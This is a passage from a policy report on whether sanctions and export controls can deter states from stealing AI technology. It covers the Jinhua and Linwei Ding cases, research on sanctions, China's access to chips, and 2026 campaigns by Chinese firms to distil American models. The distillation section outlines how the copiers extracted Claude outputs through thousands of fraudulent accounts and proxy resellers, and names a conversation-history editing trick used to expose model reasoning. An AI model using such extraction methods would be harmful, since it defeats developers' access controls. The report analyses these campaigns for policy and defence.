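Fujian Jinhua is a Chinese state-owned company set up in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. China made hardly any DRAM at the time. Jinhua built a plant budgeted at more than $5 billion and paid United Microelectronics (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop the manufacturing process. UMC hired several people from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American memory-chip maker. According to prosecutors, one of them copied more than 900 Micron files before leaving the subsidiary in 2016. The subsidiary's former head also joined UMC and later became Jinhua's president.

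Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in February 2017 and recovered devices that employees had tried to hide. Micron sued UMC and Fujian Jinhua that December. The two companies responded with patent claims in a Chinese court, which in July 2018 temporarily barred Micron from selling some products in China.

On 29 October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, and three days later the Justice Department unsealed criminal charges. Commerce justified the listing by arguing that Jinhua's new plant, probably using US technology, would threaten American suppliers of memory chips for military systems. It did not formally present the listing as a punishment for theft.

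UMC suspended its work for Jinhua within two days of the listing, and American equipment makers withdrew their engineers. Jinhua had been about to start production, but it couldn't do so without American machines and the people who maintained them. By early 2019 the press was reporting that it would halt production work. Jinhua survived, and by 2024 the trade press described it as selling older types of memory chip cheaply. The listing set Jinhua back several years, but it didn't keep China out of the industry. Another Chinese company, ChangXin Memory Technologies, began mass production in 2019 and became the country's leading DRAM maker.

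The criminal case achieved less. Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) reports that UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. President Trump had told the United Nations that the stolen designs were worth up to $8.7 billion. The fine was less than 1% of that figure and equal to three or four days of UMC's sales.

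In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua of conspiracy and economic espionage. She ruled orally, and according to Daily Journal her one-page written order does not substantively discuss her reasons. Micron had already settled with Jinhua. When it was acquitted, Jinhua had been on the Entity List for more than five years, and the verdict did not remove it.

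Commerce could act faster than the court because it had a much lower standard of proof. That makes an Entity List threat easier to carry out than a threat of prosecution. The lower standard can also weaken deterrence if governments come to expect the United States to list their most promising companies whether or not anyone steals, because theft then adds little to the penalty. Commerce said it listed Jinhua because the company threatened American suppliers, a reason that could also have applied to an honest competitor.

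In 2023, China banned Micron's chips from its critical infrastructure, and Micron, the victim of the theft, lost business. Daily Journal describes the ban as retaliation for the listing, but the Jinhua case was probably not the main reason, because the United States had already restricted chip sales to China much more broadly.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the data centres that train its AI models. Starting in spring 2022, he copied text from internal documents into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The trial concerned just over 100 of them.

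According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files Ding took described Google's AI chips, its networking cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. He did not take model weights, but a state would need this kind of know-how to train and run large models, including stolen ones.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs to build his own AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks. Prosecutors charged him the following March.

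Ding was fairly easy to identify as the person who took the files because they had gone to an account in his own name. In January 2026 a jury deliberated for about three hours and convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft convictions.

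### Why prosecutors could not prove benefit to China

The espionage charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. Ding argued before the trial that they also required proof that China had ordered the theft, but Chhabria rejected the argument.

Prosecutors had charged Ding with thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence about China came from later in 2023. That autumn he applied for a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Prosecutors also had evidence that he hoped to work with two state-controlled organisations on a supercomputer and custom chips. Chhabria said at a hearing that it was "very hard" to infer from this what Ding had intended in April.

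Prosecutors replied that the December download was part of the same crime and that Ding's plans were clear by then. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets. He found that the evidence suggested, at most, that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

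The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* draws the wider lesson that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. That distinction would matter if a private AI company were found with stolen weights. The timing problem is narrower, and better-drafted charges might have avoided it. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed it "with a few sentences".

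Ding's case is a poor guide to what would happen after a break-in by an intelligence agency. The United States had Ding and his files but couldn't prove the link to a government. An intelligence agency's involvement would itself be strong evidence of benefit to the state, but much of the proof might be secret. The hackers would also probably be out of reach. In the 2014 case, the United States could name the government unit but couldn't put anyone on trial.

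On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count had carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports it as $25,000. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If the lawyer's claim is true, the short sentence partly reflects how little the theft achieved.

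The case isn't over. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

### What the October 2026 sanctions block

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese organisations under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act: Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships linked to it. According to AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding in return for a share of the company. The State Department could impose the sanctions despite the acquittal because the act doesn't require a link to a government.

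The United States had first used the act that February, three years after it took effect. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies the targets as a Russian businessman, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates.

OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, lists five measures for the three partnerships in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026).

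| What the sanctions on the partnerships block | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Using property within US jurisdiction | Using property in China |
| Almost all transactions with Americans | Importing goods from them into the United States |
| US bank loans above $10 million a year | Loans from Chinese banks |
| Foreign exchange and bank transfers under US jurisdiction | Payments in yuan through Chinese banks |
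| Significant American investment in their shares or debt | Investment by Chinese funds and local governments |

The Treasury's notice says that the partnerships' property is blocked. VOA (2026) described the measures as "non-blocking", probably because the Treasury put the five names on a list it uses mostly for milder sanctions. A temporary licence allows some existing business to wind down until 19 January 2027.

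None of the five measures adds the partnerships to the Entity List, though China-wide chip controls still apply. The sanctions also do not recover the documents or penalise any part of the Chinese government.

The harm to the targets is probably modest. Zhisuan is a young Chinese company with little obvious need for American banks. Two of the partnerships are yuan funds, so they presumably raise most of their money in China. MiraclePlus may suffer more, because American investors and business partners will have to avoid it. Other Chinese investors now have a reason to ask founders where their technology came from. The Chinese commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

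### Who paid, and how late

The last column below gives the share of a stolen model's ordinary value that the thief would already have collected when the penalty arrived. Each share is calculated from the delay and the six-month half-life in the earlier invented example.

| Penalty | Who bore it | Delay after the theft | Value already collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment, May 2014 | Five military officers | About four years after the Westinghouse theft | Over 99% |
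| Entity List, October 2018 | Jinhua, a state-owned firm | About 30 months | 97% |
| $60 million fine, October 2020 | UMC, Jinhua's Taiwanese partner | About 54 months | Over 99% |
| Criminal charges, March 2024 | Ding | 11 months after the last charged upload | 72% |
| Prison sentence, September 2026 | Ding | 41 months | 99% |
| Sanctions, October 2026 | A start-up and its investors | 42 months | 99% |

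A late penalty can still deter a thief who expects it and cares about the future. If a government discounts future losses by 10% a year, a delay of 42 months makes a penalty seem about 28% smaller. The minimum penalty in the earlier example rises from $11 billion to about $15 billion without a race, and from $178 billion to about $248 billion with one. A government in a race may also expect the race to be over before the penalty arrives, which is a greater problem than discounting.

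Some of the delay was a choice. Commerce listed Jinhua 20 months after Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, although the listing needed no trial. In 2015, by contrast, the presidents' announcement came about four weeks after the press first reported planned sanctions. The United States could probably punish a theft of weights within weeks of attributing it if officials had already agreed on a response. But many months can pass before a theft is attributed, even when the thief works in the victim's own office. Google's inquiries did not reach Ding until December 2023, about 19 months after he started copying.

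Three famous cases can't establish how often punishment works, and thefts that a threat prevented don't appear in any record. But the cases give a government some idea of what to expect. Jinhua suffered the heaviest loss. Even if the listing had made its whole plant worthless, the loss would have been about half of the $11 billion needed to deter theft in the example without a race, and about 3% of the $178 billion needed in the example with one.

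## Studies of sanctions and chip controls: how much a penalty costs and what it changes

Published success rates for economic sanctions range from under 5% to about a third, and they mostly exclude cases where the threat alone worked. Listing a Chinese firm on the Entity List seems to cut its revenue by more than half without bankrupting it. China could also lose access to American chips as a penalty for theft, but by December 2026 it had little legal access left.

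### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, is the best-known record of sanctions. The third edition (2007) covers 204 episodes between 1914 and 2000. It gives each episode two scores from one to four, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counts as a success if the two scores multiply to nine or more, which requires at least a three on both.

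By that standard, 34% of the episodes succeeded. The rate was 51% when the sanctioning country wanted a modest policy change and 31% when it wanted to weaken the target's military. Giving up the theft of model weights might be a modest change for a state that wants a better coding assistant, but not for one that expects AI to decide the balance of power.

Robert Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, rechecked the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He concluded that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, the target had never made the demanded concession in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. Elliott replied that governments often combine sanctions with force and that both can contribute. Her point is reasonable as history, but Pape's count is the better guide to whether sanctions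 alone would stop a state from stealing weights.

### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Both counts mostly cover sanctions that governments imposed rather than only threatened. A target that would rather give in than be sanctioned can do so when threatened, so imposed sanctions fall mainly on the targets least willing to yield.

Suppose a government threatens 100 states with sanctions and 40 back down. It then sanctions the other 60, and 12 of those back down. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 20%, although the policy worked in 52% of cases. These numbers are invented, but the 2015 understanding on hacking between the United States and China followed a real threat that a list of imposed sanctions would leave out.

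The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset covers threatened sanctions as well as imposed ones. The 2014 version, by Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. Studies that use it tend to find more success than Pape did, partly because it includes many trade disputes, where the stakes are lower. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner studied American disputes over trade, labour and environmental rules. Many ended at the threat stage, and targets conceded more in those disputes than in ones where the United States imposed sanctions.

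These findings are encouraging for deterrence, but most of the threats demanded that the target change something it was doing openly. A state that steals model weights can promise to stop and continue in secret. The states that yield to threats probably also have less at stake. For a government that believes it is in a race, the low success rate of imposed sanctions is probably the more realistic guide.

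### What the Entity List costs a Chinese firm

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimate in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that being put on the Entity List cuts a firm's revenue by 58%, its assets by 36% and its workforce by 33%. They used accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare 149 firms on the list with similar firms that the Commerce Department had never added or had not yet added. They attribute any gap that opens after a listing to the listing itself, which assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths.

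Listing had no significant effect on solvency, which Albertson and colleagues take to mean that it doesn't usually drive firms out of business. But the sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, so it misses any that collapsed quickly. The study may also overstate the lost revenue, because its data don't show whether a listed firm moved its business to a new company. Just Security cites research by the risk-intelligence company Kharon, which found listed Chinese technology firms creating unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

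The average firm in the sample had annual revenue of about 700 million yuan, or roughly $100 million, before its listing, so a 58% cut comes to about $58 million a year. About 190 such firms would have to lose that much for a year to reach the $11 billion minimum penalty in the earlier example without a race. A leading AI company could lose far more than the average firm, but its government could also help it. Albertson and colleagues review studies in which the Russian state compensated sanctioned firms with subsidies, contracts and loans.

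Controls can also push firms to develop their own technology. Liu and colleagues, whose work is covered in the same review, found that a 2007 US rule on exports with military uses raised research spending by roughly 50% among the Chinese firms exposed to it. If that spending produces good substitutes, future threats to cut off American technology will be weaker.

### What a listing costs American suppliers

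*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), measured the cost of export controls to US suppliers. It covered 156 US companies whose Chinese customers the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists between 2010 and 2022. The study compared each supplier's share price, from ten days before an announcement to 20 days after, with what its usual relationship to the market would predict. The shares fell 2.5% further than predicted, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and $130 billion altogether.

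The suppliers also lost revenue and cut jobs, and within three years they had not found replacement customers in the United States or friendly countries. The listed Chinese firms did better at finding new partners. They signed up Chinese suppliers and seem to have bought more from foreign companies outside the US rules, such as the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which the Dutch government restricted only years later.

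A listing also affected Chinese companies that were not on any list. After a listing, American suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers, even when Crosignani and colleagues excluded the listed firms, and they started 60% to 68% fewer new ones. A listing is therefore a heavier penalty for China as a whole than the listed firm's accounts suggest.

The $130 billion is investors' guess about future profits, and it covers 12 years of listings. Punishing one theft by listing a few firms would cost American companies a small fraction of that. A complete break with China would cost much more. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) estimates that US firms would lose about $77 billion of chip-industry sales in the first year, while South Korean firms would gain $21 billion and European ones $15 billion. Long's employer, the think tank ITIF, opposes broad controls. CSIS's *Back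 & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the New York Fed authors, accepts that controls reduce sales but argues that losing ground to foreign competitors is the greater danger. Both arguments imply that US punishment of China would be more effective and cost the United States less if other chip-producing countries joined in.

### The chips China can still get

The United States loosened its chip controls on China in December 2025. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which predates its Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its policy of refusing licences by default for the H200 and similar chips with a review of each application.

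By the end of May, the United States had approved 879,000 of the more than 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship to China (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Far fewer arrived. China requires its own import licences, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them without saying why or whether it would resume (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

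Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. The White House said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). On 19 November the Commerce Department introduced a rule to restrict this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

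"Significant" means more than 12 million units on Commerce's scale of processing performance, or about 760 H200s, counted across linked data centres. On the earlier assumptions, that many chips could run 760 to 7,600 copies of a stolen model. That would be plenty for a hacking campaign, but not enough to speed up a whole country's AI research.

Smuggling is another way around chip controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded in December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China and said Nvidia had not known, as Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

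China's own chip production is harder to judge. In June 2025, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. By August 2026, James said domestic chips led the Chinese market. Yet Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in July that China was becoming more dependent on American technology. Both could be right, because few American chips get into China, so Chinese chips can lead sales there while the country's top developers still train their best models on American chips abroad.

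| Source of computing power | Position in early December 2026 | What a penalty could still remove |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Sales to China barred | Only the hope of future sales |
| H200s and similar chips | Licences possible, but Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s | Existing licences and future approvals |
| Data centres abroad | Licences needed for large-scale use by Chinese companies | Those licences, and smaller rentals |
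| Smuggled chips | Already illegal | Nothing, except through better enforcement |
| Chinese-made chips | Outside US sales licences | Foreign equipment and parts used to make them |

### Why selling chips for leverage can backfire

The United States can't threaten to withhold chips it already withholds, and its export controls now cover more goods. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

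Rough numbers show how much cutting off chip sales might add to a threat. Suppose an H200 costs a Chinese buyer $30,000 and is worth $60,000 to it, though both figures are guesses. The buyer would then lose $30,000 for each H200 it could not buy. The last two columns compare the loss with the minimum penalties in the earlier invented example.

| Sales that a theft would cut off | Loss to Chinese buyers | Compared with $11 billion (no race) | Compared with $178 billion (race) |
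|---|---|---|---|
| One year at the pace of Nvidia's third quarter | $9.6 billion | 87% | 5% |
| All 879,000 approved chips | $26 billion | 240% | 15% |
| All 3.4 million requested chips | $102 billion | 930% | 57% |

The threat of losing large chip sales could therefore deter a state that wants the weights for ordinary purposes. In the race example, the threat would be too weak even if companies were sold everything they asked for. While Nvidia isn't shipping, the first row matters only if Chinese buyers expect sales to resume.

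Selling chips also makes stolen weights more useful, because the thief can run more copies. In the race example, if 879,000 more chips increased the weights' effect on the state's chance of winning from 1 percentage point to 1.2, the minimum penalty would rise by $33 billion. The threat to cut off those chips would be worth only $26 billion, so the sale would make theft harder to deter. Without a race, the sale would probably make theft easier to deter, because even a 50% increase in the weights' ordinary value would raise the minimum penalty by only about $7 billion.

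The leverage also shrinks as Nvidia delivers the chips, because a threat to stop selling affects only future deliveries. The chips already in China can run a stolen model for years.

Renting computing power to Chinese companies would avoid part of this problem. The owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at once, and a spy agency would be foolish to run stolen weights on someone else's machines. The new licensing rule could help the United States use rented chips as a deterrent, if it grants licences and makes clear that a theft would end them. China could still move its ordinary work to rented chips and run the stolen model on its own. It could also refuse to depend on American chips, which may be one reason it has limited H200 imports.

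### Rare earths and the cost of retaliation

China mines and refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them. Magnets ran short within weeks, and Ford temporarily closed a car plant in Chicago.

In autumn 2025 the United States suspended a penalty after China threatened wider export controls. At the end of September, the Commerce Department had introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule would have stopped much of the evasion through subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met at the end of the month and agreed a truce, and on 10 November Commerce suspended the rule for a year. China suspended its October controls too.

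The two governments were also fighting over tariffs and port fees, so the Affiliates Rule wasn't the only reason for China's move. But the truce still restricts what the United States can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. On the day this extension began, China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for two months (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). If Commerce let the Affiliates Rule take effect to punish a theft, China could stop honouring its side of the truce in response.

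Just Security reports that the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths and little protection against a long cut-off in supply. A state that knows this can reasonably doubt that the United States would carry out a severe threat. If fear of retaliation makes the United States half as likely to act, the minimum penalty needed to deter theft doubles.

A harsher threat may not solve this, since it would give China more reason to retaliate and the United States more reason not to carry it out. American rare-earth stockpiles and refineries could strengthen deterrence by making the existing threat easier to believe.

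### Which states have the most to lose

| State | Already lost | What a theft could still cost it | Main reason to doubt the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The best AI chips and much chipmaking equipment | Chip licences, rented computing power, wider trade and banking | Retaliation |
| Russia | Most trade with the West, and access to its frozen reserves | Hopes of sanctions relief, and foreign buyers for its oil | Relief may depend on the war in Ukraine |
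| North Korea | Nearly all legal trade except with China | Trade with China | China would have to cooperate |
| A US ally | Very little | Chips, intelligence sharing, military protection | The United States needs the ally |

China has by far the most money left to lose. Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2015), in *The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth*, estimated that US sanctions lower a target's growth by 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year for seven years. In an economy of about $20 trillion, that would mean a loss of at least $150 billion in the first year and more each year after. Over two years the loss would exceed the $178 billion needed in the race example. But most countries in such studies are much smaller than China and far less able to retaliate, so the estimate mainly shows that a large enough penalty is possible, not that it is likely.

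Russia has less left to lose from new sanctions. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut off its largest banks and barred sales of advanced chips. The United States could still punish a theft by keeping some measures that Russia expected to end. That threat would be weak if Russia expected no relief anyway, or if American negotiators cared more about ending the war than about punishing the theft.

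More American sanctions would add almost no penalty for North Korea. When the FBI blamed it in February 2025 for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the United States had hardly any legal trade with it left to cut off. North Korea also has few advanced chips, so it would gain less than China from running a stolen model. It could still use one for hacking or sell the files, and probably only security or disruption would prevent that.

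Relative to its size, an ally has much more to lose from US penalties than Russia or North Korea does. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. It cancelled the purchase after the United States threatened to hold up financing for a reactor and warned of damage to the alliance. Hufbauer and colleagues count this as a success. Some partners now also depend on the United States for AI chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Losing future approvals could set back their plans by years.

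The United States has sometimes punished firms in allied countries. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery in breach of the CoCom embargo. In 1988 Congress barred both from US government contracts for three years, and Japan tightened its export laws. The United States has been more forgiving when the ally's government was responsible. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who spied for Israel, was sentenced to life in prison in 1987 and served 30 years, but Israel continued to receive about $3 billion a year in American aid.

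## Observed conduct: model copying under threat of sanctions in 2026

Chinese AI companies kept copying American models through much of 2026 while US officials threatened to punish them for it. They used distillation rather than weight theft, but this is still the closest thing to a public test of whether threatened penalties change what copiers do. By early December the United States had publicly accused six companies but had not announced a penalty against any of them for distillation.

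### The warnings and the copying

On 12 February OpenAI told a House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had written code to get around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. According to Just Security, commercial proxy services provided the access, and new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

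*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. If the companies got equal shares, each would have 8 to 21 times as many tokens as Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to teach its R1 model from worked examples.

The government responded in April. On the 22nd the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In a memorandum the next day, NSTM-4, the White House science office described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China, and promised to hold them accountable. TechRadar reported that the State Department also sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asking its diplomats to raise the problem with other governments. China's embassy in Washington called the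 White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic next accused people linked to Alibaba's AI lab of collecting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts (eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Anthropic dated the campaign from 22 April, the day of the committee vote, to 5 June. It later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day (The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

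The first Alibaba count averages 640,000 exchanges a day and the second 1.6 million. Some of the increase could come from better detection, since the two periods overlap and Anthropic had longer to investigate. But there is no sign in either count that Alibaba held back because of the April warnings.

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily responded on July 27 with *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Anthropic's count for Alibaba stops at the end of that month, so it can't show whether Alibaba cut back on copying afterwards.

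Other evidence suggests the copying continued. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, writes that Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude in October. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found developers using increasingly sophisticated methods (*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). But these accounts don't give monthly totals, so a modest decline after July could have gone unnoticed.

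### The September advisory

In September, three US agencies issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

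Saying that a government knows its companies are breaking a foreign competitor's terms of use is a much weaker accusation than saying it directed them to. The advisory also gets dates wrong. It includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in January 2025. The mistake doesn't undermine the main accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had made separately, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

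The agencies advised American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they found and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. The agencies did not threaten the six companies.

### Which penalties the United States had imposed by December

In June the United States came close to blacklisting DeepSeek, one of the accused. A panel of officials approved adding it, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Collins (2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*) reports that the case against DeepSeek was that it had helped China's military and intelligence services, and links the delay to President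 Trump's meeting with President Xi.

Zhou wrote on 15 October that the United States had not put any Chinese model maker on the Entity List over distillation. It added seven companies to the list in late November, but the official reason, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), was a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips.

| Measure | Target | Stated reason |
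|---|---|---|
| Entity List, January 2025 | Z.AI, then usually called Zhipu | Helping to modernise China's military |
| Entity List, approved but withheld in June 2026 | DeepSeek, CXMT and over 100 others | For DeepSeek, military and intelligence support |
| Trade-secret sanctions, October 2026 | Linwei Ding's start-up and its investors | Theft of Google's secrets |
| Licensing rule, November 2026 | Large-scale use of foreign data centres by Chinese companies | Access to advanced US chips |
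| Entity List, November 2026 | Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia | Risk of chip diversion |

Some of these measures hurt the accused companies. Speedmatrix, one of the seven firms listed in November, had reportedly run Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

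A year's delay would be a heavy penalty for a company whose models lose their lead within months. But the licensing rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil, so Moonshot wouldn't get its computing power back by stopping. A similar restriction might have deterred copying if the United States had threatened it in advance and offered to spare companies that stopped.

### Better safeguards may have done more than threats

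Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that one cause was that protections against distillation had become more effective. In October, for example, Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, a trick that can expose a model's reasoning.

This evidence is thin because it comes from one anonymous source and concerns one delayed model. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and says it performs as well as models about three times its size. If so, the delay may do the company little harm. Still, although Uren (2026) was pessimistic in July in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, by late November The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described companies under pressure from both Washington and the American developers.

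The Reuters findings are compatible with this. Copiers may be using more elaborate methods because the simple ones have stopped working.

### Proposals to punish distillation

Just Security published a three-phase plan in which the Commerce Department would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, with an exception for talks on AI safety. The listing would override the looser policy on H200 sales for those three companies, but it wouldn't stop them from renting chips abroad.

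In the second phase, the president would declare a national emergency over the copying of American models. An executive order would bar US cloud companies from providing the three companies with computing power for training, and the Treasury could freeze the assets of executives, engineers and proxy operators who had taken part. If the copying continued, the United States would move to a third phase, in which it would put full blocking sanctions on the companies and threaten foreign cloud providers that kept serving them. Each step would come with conditions for easing the pressure, such as a promise to stop copying, which the United States could verify.

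CNAS proposes using similar powers, but against the middlemen first. The US would list the foreign proxy services, then freeze their assets and forbid American companies to serve the Chinese developers. It would impose full sanctions on the developers only if they continued. US diplomats would tell Beijing and the companies beforehand exactly what conduct would trigger each step.

Sanctioning resellers first has some appeal because sanctions on an obscure reseller are less likely to start a trade fight than sanctions on Alibaba. But resellers are easy to replace. CNAS found that the reseller CloseAI lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, so resellers already plan for some punishment.

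The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) suggests considering the copiers for the Entity List, assessing whether to sanction them under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, and developing minimum defensive standards for companies that provide AI models. H.R. 8283 would make delay harder to hide by requiring the Entity List committee to decide formally on each company the State Department identified. But the committee had already approved listing DeepSeek in June, and the White House held the listing back.

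### Objections to sanctions

Distillation is a common and often legitimate technique, and it is unclear which laws these campaigns broke. IAPS concedes that counting a model's answers as a trade secret under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act would be "a novel interpretation". Prosecutors might instead bring charges over the fraudulent accounts, but they would struggle to get defendants out of China.

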